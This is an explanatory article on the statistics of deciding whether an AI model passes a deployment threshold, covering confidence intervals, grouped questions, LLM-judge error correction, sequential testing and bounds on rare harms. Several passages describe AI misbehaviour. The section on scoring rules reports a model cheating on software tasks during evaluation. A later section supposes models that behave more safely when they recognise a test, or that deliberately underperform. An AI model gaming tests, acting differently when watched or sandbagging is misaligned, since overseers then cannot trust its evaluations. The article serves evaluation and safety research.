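A developer can't show that a model is below a threshold if nobody knows where the threshold is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and Anthropic's 2025 policy scored highest.

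Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative danger thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without stating how much uplift would be meaningful. None of the twelve scored above 10% for setting measurable safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The lack of such targets is a serious gap when a company responds to doubt about a threshold by applying safeguards instead of blocking release, because the release then depends on whether those safeguards are adequate.

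Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also made subjective judgments, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write one of the policies. But the policies' vague wording is easy to confirm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-testing non-profit METR, compares the companies' definitions. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training, OpenAI's is one that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Microsoft's is one that can give "meaningful uplift". Only OpenAI's definition includes a baseline for comparison, the tools available in 2021.

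With definitions like these, two careful people could disagree about whether the 1.4-times uplift in the biology trial crosses the threshold. They also couldn't run an equivalence test, because they would have no agreed value for $M$. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI has done this for AI self-improvement, where one threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

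## What a confidence interval leaves out

All four views depend on knowing how uncertain a result is. In the running example, the interval from 87.4% to 95.0% assumes that the 200 questions are independent, that the scoring is correct and that the test resembles the work the model will do. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the interval may be too narrow or in the wrong place.

### Questions that come in groups

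Many tests include several questions about the same passage, or several problems made from one template by changing the names and numbers. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Five questions about one passage therefore provide less information than one question about each of five passages.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. For a large test, the formula amounts to

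$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ about passage $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall score and $n$ is the number of questions. The inner sum is the number of correct answers on a passage minus the number expected from the overall score.

Suppose the 200 questions in the running example cover 40 passages, with five questions on each, and the model's 16 mistakes all come from just four passages, with four mistakes on each.

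- At 92%, the expected number of correct answers per passage is 4.6.
- The four bad passages have one correct answer each, a difference of −3.6. The other 36 have five, a difference of 0.4.
- The sum of the squares is 4 × 12.96 + 36 × 0.16 = 57.6. Its square root is 7.59, and dividing by 200 gives a standard error of 3.8 points.

The ordinary standard error is 1.9 points, but because the mistakes are clustered within passages, the test is only about as precise as one with 51 independent questions. Wilson's interval for 51 questions runs from about 81% to 97%. If a team ignored this much clustering and used guarded acceptance, a model just below the threshold would pass about 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. If each of the 16 mistakes were in a different passage, the clustered standard error would be 1.5 points, and the ordinary interval would not be too narrow.

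The size of the correction varies a lot between real tests. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. On MGSM, which asks each maths question in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was 3.05 times as large.

Correcting a confidence interval for grouped questions is unreliable when a test has only a few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew repeated tests of 100 maths problems from a larger pool and had a small language model answer them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as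 with 100, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time. An interval computed by resampling whole templates still contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten templates provide little evidence of how much templates differ.

Qiu's solution is to estimate those differences from earlier results. If each group has $m$ questions and the correlation between scores in the same group is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

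$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In a separate set of problems, $\rho$ was 0.74, which means widening the interval by a factor of 2.8 for groups of ten. Widening the ordinary intervals this way raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with grouped problems. The method worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

Repeated runs of the same question also form groups. The job-search company Indeed (2026) treats several outputs for the same input as a cluster when calculating intervals. Suppose a team runs its 200 questions five times, the model gives the same answers every time, and the team counts 920 correct answers out of 1,000. Wilson's interval would then run from 90.2% to 93.5% and the model would pass, even though the four extra runs added no information about how it would do on other questions.

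### Small tests and short error bars

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models with known accuracies on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often different 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. The textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often on shorter tests. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to 95%.

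That average understates the problem for a gate with a high threshold. On a 200-question test with a 90% threshold, a model needs 187 correct answers for the textbook interval to be wholly above the threshold, compared with 189 for Wilson's. With the textbook interval, a model whose true accuracy is just below 90% would pass about 5.6% of the time, more than twice the intended 2.5%. On a 20-question test, a perfect score would pass with the textbook interval but not with Wilson's, and the same model would pass about 12% of the time with the textbook one.

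Small tests are harder to analyse when their questions come in groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every size they tried.

A more basic mistake is to treat an error bar of one standard error as a 95% interval. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. According to Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies often draw bars of this length and often don't label them. In the running example, the bar would extend from 90.1% to 93.9%, and someone who took it for a 95% interval would conclude that the model had cleared the threshold.

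### One run of a safety test

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four models refused 876 harmful requests. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, making them far smaller than frontier models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks words). An LLM judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

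The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model for which Larsen reports this comparison, a single run agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Some of these changes came from the judge. When Larsen used a different judge for the Llama answers, the share of requests with at least one change fell from 32% to 27.3%.

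A 7.5% disagreement rate makes the overall refusal rate wrong by less than 7.5 points, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The ordinary confidence interval already covers the remaining error, but it doesn't show whether an individual request is safe. If a request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. If 100 people make the same request after release, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer. A rule that blocks deployment after any serious failure should therefore specify how many times to repeat each request.

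The temperature used in the evaluation also has to match real use. A team might set it to zero to get steadier results, but Miller warns that this can change the score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one third to 100%. Its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer it considers more likely, so it is right on the three-quarters of questions where that chance was above half. Its score rises to 75%, but customers who use it at the normal temperature still get right answers only 67% of the time.

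### Judges that make mistakes

LLM judges can have much larger errors. Zeloni and colleagues had two of OpenAI's older models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4o, judge the same 1,200 cases on whether an answer was supported by the documents provided with it. They measured each judge by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good answer higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

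The cheaper judge scored 0.603, barely better than guessing, although its output was always in the right format and its explanations were plausible. The stronger one scored 0.783 overall, ranging from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on questions written by experts. With only 100 cases in each of the 12 datasets, some of this range is due to chance, but probably not most of it. The reference labels also came from language models, which the benchmark's makers had calibrated against human judgments, so the labels may contain errors.

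#### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. For a true pass rate $\theta$, the judge's expected pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts good answers that pass and the second counts bad answers that pass by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

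$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose an LLM judge scored the running example, and that it passes 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Then $q_1$ is 0.98, $q_0$ is 0.60, and the observed pass rate of 92% implies

$$\theta = \frac{0.92+0.60-1}{0.60+0.98-1} = \frac{0.52}{0.58} = 0.897$$

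The estimated true rate is about 89.7%, just below the requirement. On average, this judge would give a model with a true rate of exactly 90% a score of 92.2%, so even simple acceptance should require 185 correct answers instead of 180.

This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below about 95.2% and underrates those above it. A very good model gives so few wrong answers that the judge rejects more correct answers than it passes wrong ones.

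The correction also widens the interval, because it divides every sampling error by 0.58. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would run from 81.7% to 94.9%. But the team has to estimate those rates by having people label a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers, it would run from 81.0% to 98.5%, more than twice the width of the uncorrected one.

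An unreliable judge therefore makes good models more likely to be rejected. If the team knew the error rates exactly and used guarded acceptance, a model would need 192 passes out of 200 from this judge. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would get that many only about two-thirds of the time. With perfect scoring, it would be accepted 98% of the time.

#### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail with a poor judge. The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The variance of the corrected score grows in proportion to $1/J^2$, so halving $J$ roughly doubles the width of the interval.

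A judge may also be better at marking one model's answers than another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler found that those error rates can differ greatly between models. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. When he applied one model's calibration to both, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The same judges were more consistent on maths questions.

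The team should therefore check the previous version's calibration on the new candidate before reusing it. A safer method is to estimate the pass rate from human labels on the candidate's own answers and use the judge to refine the estimate. In the simplest version, the team takes the human pass rate on the labelled answers, adds the judge's pass rate on the full test, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers. If people pass 90% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 92% of the full test and 93% of the labelled answers, the estimate is 90 + 92 − 93 = 89%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method was more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was poor.

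The open-source tool *CIGate* uses the Rogan-Gladen correction to adjust for bias in the judge before deciding whether to accept a software change. It gives no decision on a criterion if the judge is no better than chance or the interval is too wide. But it blocks a change only when there is strong evidence that quality has dropped by more than the tolerance, so it accepts some changes because the evidence against them is weak. In its published example, the corrected score for handling refusals fell by 16.7 points, but the tool still marked it "ok".

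### Scoring rules and harnesses

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with 50% success. The figures reported by R&D World show that the result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. The last column compares each figure with an illustrative 24-hour limit.

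| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Compared with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 | Inconclusive |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Above |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting them all as successes may overstate it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The interval around 71 hours includes the uncertainty in the remaining data, but not the doubt about whether METR should have discarded the rest.

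The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If deployment required a score of 90%, the model would pass only with the Provider Adapter harness.

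TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol when it enabled two settings, retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

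The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a product is good enough, a team should test with the harness its customers will use. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer should use the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly build. A team that compares two versions to decide whether to deploy should test both with the same harness. TNW says that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

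### Tests that differ from real use

Even when a team scores every answer correctly, the test questions may not represent the tasks people use models for. Bowyer and colleagues note that this is generally true of large, well-known benchmarks. Zeloni and colleagues note that company test sets often contain extra critical cases, so the average score doesn't describe performance on ordinary traffic.

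When the team knows what real traffic looks like, it can reweight the results to match. Suppose the model in the running example got 144 of 150 routine questions right (96%) and 40 of 50 difficult ones (80%), for a total of 184. If half of customers' questions are difficult, the expected accuracy in use is 88%, with an approximate interval from 82% to 94%. Reweighting can't help with kinds of questions that aren't in the test.

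Test items can also be easier than real ones because the model saw them in training. OpenAI addressed this by giving Astra newer software flaws to exploit. A quality test needs the same precaution. If a model scores much higher on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have seen the old ones in training.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of risky requests in ordinary use but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the test requests. Its measured harm rate would be about 2%. With 10,000 requests, the interval would run from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the model would clearly pass a 3% limit despite its 4% harm rate in ordinary use. A larger test would narrow the interval around 2% without correcting the error. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the equivalent problem is a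 model that deliberately performs below its ability.

Teams can look for this by writing two versions of the same request, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing the answers. If a product is easy to withdraw, they can also compare the test results with results from a limited release. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the model behaves the same everywhere, because it may recognise both versions of the request as tests.

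### What a wider interval can include

A confidence interval can account for a source of error if the team has data to estimate its size. Such sources include the choice of questions, the grouping of questions, variation between runs, and a judge's mistakes, if people have measured them on the candidate model's own answers. HiBayES, a framework from the UK government's AI testing institute (UK AISI), combines several levels of variation in one statistical model. It is intended for evaluations with nested tasks, few samples and outputs that vary between runs.

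Together, these errors can make the interval much wider. If the running example had both the concentrated mistakes and the judge described above, its standard error would be 3.8/0.58, or about 6.5 points. The interval would run from roughly 77% to 100%, even if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly. A gate based on the original interval would rely on precision the test doesn't have.

A team can't make an allowance for a wrong answer key, an unsuitable harness, an unrepresentative test or a model that recognises the test unless it has separate evidence of how large the effect is. An arbitrary allowance of three points, for example, would be falsely reassuring when changing the harness can move a score by 37. The team needs to check for these problems before the gate runs, using conditions it has written down in advance.

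| Check before the gate runs | Reason not to use the result |
|---|---|
| People label a sample of the candidate's answers | The judge falls short of a minimum accuracy, or the sample is too small to tell |
| Experts review the answer key, starting with questions that several strong models "miss" | The remaining errors could change the verdict |
| The team scores the test under each defensible rule for cheating, timeouts and partial answers | The verdict depends on which rule it chooses |
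| The team compares the test harness with the product, or with what an attacker could build | Tools, memory or time limits differ in ways that affect the score |
| The team compares test questions with real requests | The test omits an important kind of request |
| The team compares requests that look like tests with disguised ones | The model behaves differently on the two |

Zeloni and colleagues describe a detailed version of the first check. They require at least 100 labelled cases before a judge can influence a release, and the rarer label must make up at least 30% of them. Two people label each case independently, and their rate of agreement is a realistic ceiling for the judge's agreement with people. A judge can block a release only if the lower end of the interval for its accuracy is high enough and the interval is narrow enough. Until then, its scores can only be used to send cases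 to a person. The approval applies to one exact version of the judge, its instructions and its pass mark, so the team has to repeat the check when the provider updates the model.

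## Whether more testing can settle a borderline result

Asking the model more questions can settle an inconclusive result if the model's true accuracy is far enough from the threshold and the team decides how it will use the extra results before seeing them. If the team keeps testing until it gets the answer it wants, the result is unreliable. Very rare harms may require more questions than the team can feasibly ask.

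### How many questions it takes

To pass under guarded acceptance, a model has to score at least 1.96 standard deviations above the threshold. If the threshold is $t$ and the score is a distance $d$ above it, the number of questions $n$ follows directly:

$$d \ge z\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{z^2\,t(1-t)}{d^2}$$

In the running example, this is 3.8416 × 0.09/0.02² = 864.4, so the model would pass if it kept scoring 92% over 865 questions. The distance is squared, so halving it quadruples the number. At 91%, the model would need 3,458 questions. (Epstein's estimate of about 350 questions for his medical benchmark comes from the same kind of calculation.)

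But a model with a true accuracy of 92% won't score exactly 92%. On 865 questions, it would pass only about half the time. To plan a test properly, a team also has to choose its power, which here is the chance that a model with a given true accuracy $p$ will pass:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{t(1-t)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-t)^2}$$

For a two-sided 95% interval and 80% power, the two constants are 1.96 and 0.84. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this formula to plan a test of how often LLM judges change their verdicts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 185 items, and detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes 477.

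| True accuracy | Questions needed if the score equals the true accuracy | Questions needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 3,458 | about 6,870 |
| 92% | 865 | about 1,670 |
| 93% | 385 | about 720 |
| 95% | 139 | about 240 |

If a model's true score is exactly at the 90% threshold, lengthening the test will not settle the result, because the 95% confidence interval will still include the threshold about 95% of the time.

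The team doesn't know which row of the table applies to its model. If every accuracy was equally likely before testing, a model with 184 correct answers out of 200 has about a 45% chance of passing and about a 2% chance of being blocked once the team extends the test to 865 questions. In slightly more than half of cases, the result would still be inconclusive. A team should therefore decide in advance how many questions it is willing to pay for.

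Asking the same 200 questions again is easier than writing new ones but helps less, because it only averages out the randomness in the model's answers. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. New questions cannot correct a biased judge either, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that the reliability of LLM-judged benchmarks levels off as items are added.

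### Comparing two versions on the same questions

A team checking whether an update is worse than the current version can get a narrower interval, without writing new questions, by giving both versions the same ones. In the earlier example, both versions answered the same 200 questions, the update got one fewer right, and the interval ran from −4.3 to +3.3 points. If each version had answered its own set of 200, the interval would have run from −5.7 to +4.7, and the update would not have passed with a five-point margin. Each version would have needed about 380 questions to match the narrower interval.

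The gain comes from questions that are easy or hard for both versions. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where the last term is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same question. In the example, both versions were right on 177 questions and both were wrong on eight. Those questions contribute nothing to the difference, which depends only on the 15 where the versions disagreed.

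*Mi-Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal AI assistants, sorts test questions into these same groups to decide whether to accept a change. It applies McNemar's test, which checks whether the split among the changed answers (eight to seven here) is more lopsided than coin tosses would usually produce. Before the full test, a quick check on 50 to 100 questions rejects any change that typically loses more than two points. With 50 questions, a net loss of two correct answers is enough to reject the change. An update as good as the current version would fail this check about one time in five if it changed answers as often as in the example.

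The number of questions a paired test needs depends on how many answers change between the two versions of a model, not on how accurate the versions are. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many questions a team needs to show that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper copy, performs about as well as the original. For an 80% chance of showing this when the two are truly equal, the median was 825 questions with a three-point margin, 1,855 with a two-point margin and 7,420 with a one-point margin. With a two-point margin, the general-knowledge test MMLU needed 2,164 questions, but the harder science test GPQA needed only 749.

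In the update example, 7.5% of the answers changed. If the two versions are equally good and the margin is two points, the update needs about 1,470 shared questions for an 80% chance of passing. If each version were tested on a separate set, each set would need roughly 2,900 questions. In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

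The AGO gate doesn't use pairing. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as cautious because it sends more cases to review, which is true of the stricter profile. At the default cut-off of 0.5, ignoring pairing makes almost no difference to which versions the gate releases, because it widens the distribution without moving its centre, and most of the distribution stays on the same side of the cut-off. Ignoring pairing also makes a block less likely.

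*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, passes a version only if the test finds no significant loss and was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one. This stops a team from passing a version by running a tiny test. But if that chance (the test's power) is 80%, a version that has lost exactly the amount the team cares about can still pass up to 20% of the time. The non-inferiority rule, with its two-sided 95% interval, limits this to about 2.5%.

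Pairing doesn't usually help with a fixed threshold. If the requirement is 90% accuracy, a precise estimate of the difference between two versions doesn't help much unless the team also has a precise estimate of the older version's accuracy.

### Retesting until a model passes

A model with a true accuracy of 88% has a 22.7% chance of passing a 200-question test under simple acceptance. Suppose that the team gives it up to three tests, each with fresh questions, and accepts any pass. The chance of release is then

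$$1-(1-0.227)^3 = 0.54$$

With ten tests, it is 92%. More generally, *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves that if every check has at least some fixed chance, however small, of being misleadingly good, a team that waits long enough for a good result will eventually get one.

The team's mistake is throwing away the failed tests. If it pooled all three and required 540 correct answers out of 600, the same model would pass only about 7% of the time. Guarded acceptance makes retesting less dangerous, but a model just below 90%, which passes a single test less than 2% of the time, still has about a 16% chance of passing at least one of ten.

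Choosing the best of many checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, has the same effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 88% and each answers a different set of 200 questions. The best score will average about 91.5%, and there is a 92% chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 90%. If all ten answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

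Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark with 500 tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

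Selection can even make a harmful change look like an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by an amount equal to the measurement noise. If both are one point, the change appears to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by about 1.5 points on average, so the one-point loss looks like a gain of about half a point.

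The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and then test only that checkpoint on another. Any luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over to the new questions. However, splitting the questions this way leaves the team with fewer for the final decision.

The problem remains even with fresh questions if the team can keep submitting new candidates. Lonkar therefore gives each attempt a smaller share of a fixed error budget, in proportion to $1/j^2$ for attempt number $j$. The shares never total more than the budget, however many attempts the team makes, and the count doesn't restart after a rejection. If the running example had a total budget of 2.5%, the first attempt would get 1.52%, the second 0.38% and the third 0.17%. The pass marks on successive 200-question tests would be 190, 191 and 192, an increase small enough that a team has little reason not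 to count its attempts.

### Planning when to look

Extending an inconclusive test also gives the model a second chance to pass. Suppose a team passes a model with 189 or more correct answers out of 200, extends any inconclusive test to 865 questions, and uses an ordinary 95% interval both times. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would pass almost 4% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for a single long test. If the team checked the results five times, after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 questions, the model would pass roughly 7% of the time. Lonkar therefore allows additional sampling only if the team planned it in advance or uses a method designed for repeated checks.

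#### Group-sequential limits

Medical researchers have long used group-sequential designs, which set a small number of looks at the data in advance and make each one stricter than an ordinary test. The O'Brien-Fleming limits, a common choice, require very strong evidence at the first look and relax towards the ordinary standard by the last. With five looks and a total false-pass risk of about 2.5%, the limits for a 90% requirement are as follows.

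| Questions so far | Correct answers to pass | Correct answers to block |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 160 or fewer |
| 400 | 380 | 340 or fewer |
| 600 | 560 | 520 or fewer |
| 800 | 740 | 700 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 920 | 880 or fewer |

The model passes when it is 20 correct answers ahead of a 90% score, and the gate blocks it when it is 20 behind. With 184 correct answers, the running example is only four ahead, so testing continues. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would pass by 400 questions about half the time and by 600 almost always. The early looks raise the passing mark at 1,000 questions by only one correct answer, from the 919 required by a single test to 920. If the model is still between the limits after 1,000 questions, the case goes to a person. Adding a sixth look at that point would break the guarantee.

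#### E-processes

An e-process lets the team look after every question and stop whenever it likes. It treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the model falls short:

- The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each answer being correct.
- The odds are fair for a model with an accuracy of exactly 90%. In one suitable bet, the money grows by 2.2% after a correct answer and shrinks by 20% after a wrong one.
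- For a 90% model, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.022 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, so the team neither gains nor loses on average. For a weaker model, it loses.
- The model passes if the money ever reaches 40 units.

The limit of 40 comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however long the game lasts. The team therefore can't push this chance above 2.5% by choosing when to stop.

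After 184 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, the team would have about 1.6 units, far short of 40. If the model kept scoring 92%, it would pass after about 1,560 questions, compared with 865 for a single test. Allowing the team to stop at any time makes the test longer for borderline models, although a clearly good model can finish early.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of marking by predicting how unmarked answers would score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bases its predictions on earlier models' results on the same benchmark. *CELEUS* (2026) also chooses the most informative answers to mark next, and reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer marked answers than the methods it was compared with. It still needs the model to answer every question, so it mainly reduces marking.

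The saving may not help a small team with a release decision. CELEUS first estimates the score on a fixed pool of questions, then widens the interval to cover questions outside the pool. If half of a 5% allowed error rate is assigned to the widening step, a pool of 200 questions adds about 10 points to each side of the interval. Reducing that to two points would take a pool of nearly 5,500 questions, no matter how the method chooses which ones to mark.

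A valid stopping rule also can't make a poor measure accurate. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same betting idea to decide when enough of a model's sampled answers agree. It warns that if the model is confidently wrong, the test will quickly certify the wrong answer.

#### A trial with coding tasks

Cho and Sun tested an e-process on the release of single outputs, not models. A small coding model made ten successive attempts at each programming task. After each attempt, they applied a rule to the results of 30 visible tests to decide whether to release the program. They then used 70 hidden tests to check whether the program was correct.

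A raw score can be misleading, so the study compared it with the scores of 170 earlier programs that had done well on the visible tests but were wrong. Of these, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests. A perfect score was thus only moderate evidence of success, and the e-process needed several good scores before it released a program.

| Release rule | Released on 30 tasks with no correct attempt | Released on 148 tasks with a correct attempt | Average attempt at release on those 148 tasks |
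|---|---|---|---|
| Model seems confident | 76.7% | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| Visible score is high and stable | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.5 |
| E-process, 20% false-release limit | 3.3% | 80.4% | 4.3 |
| E-process, 10% limit | 0% | 77.0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, 5% limit | 0% | 74.3% | 7.2 |

The e-process nearly eliminated false releases, but it took two to three times as many attempts as the simpler rules and never released a program for about a quarter of the solvable tasks. Where it made no false releases in 30 tasks, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. Its guarantee also assumes that the 170 earlier failures were at least as deceptive as those the system will meet in use. A rule for deploying AI models would need its own evidence for such an assumption, but would involve a similar trade-off between false releases and delay.

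### Harms too rare to appear in the test

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, the chance that it gives none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound after a clean test, the team looks for the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a model produces no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result would clearly meet a maximum limit of 1%, but it provides little evidence about whether the model meets a limit of one in 1,000. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would produce no harmful answers to the 520 requests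 59.4% of the time.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The eight test suites Kaur examined each had at most 2,100 prompts, so they can give useful evidence about harms that occur once in 100 prompts but not about those that occur once in 10,000. Groups of similar prompts also weaken the evidence about harms, as they do for accuracy.

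Comparing two versions of a model takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one version's harm rate. A team would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a 1% harm rate. With the AdvBench prompts, the chance is only 22.6%.

#### When a larger benchmark is not enough

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change a developer's beliefs. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and one harmful answer among them multiplies the odds by 1.54, so neither result should change the developer's beliefs much.

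If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two harm rates were equally likely before testing, a clean result must reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 to justify release. That requires 915 prompts when the higher rate is one in 100, and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000.

When the failure rates being compared are low enough, no affordable benchmark is large enough to distinguish between them. Kaur assumes a maximum of 100,000 independent prompts and requires only that a clean result halve the odds of the higher rate. A benchmark of that size can't do this if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. At one in 100,000, for example, 100,000 clean prompts would reduce the odds by only 39%.

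This boundary depends on the difference being tested, here between a harm rate and one half as large, and on the number of prompts. A developer with the budget for a million independent prompts could lower it tenfold. But a model with millions of users may receive more than a million requests in a day, so a harm too rare to appear in the test could still happen regularly after release.

#### Better tests instead of larger ones

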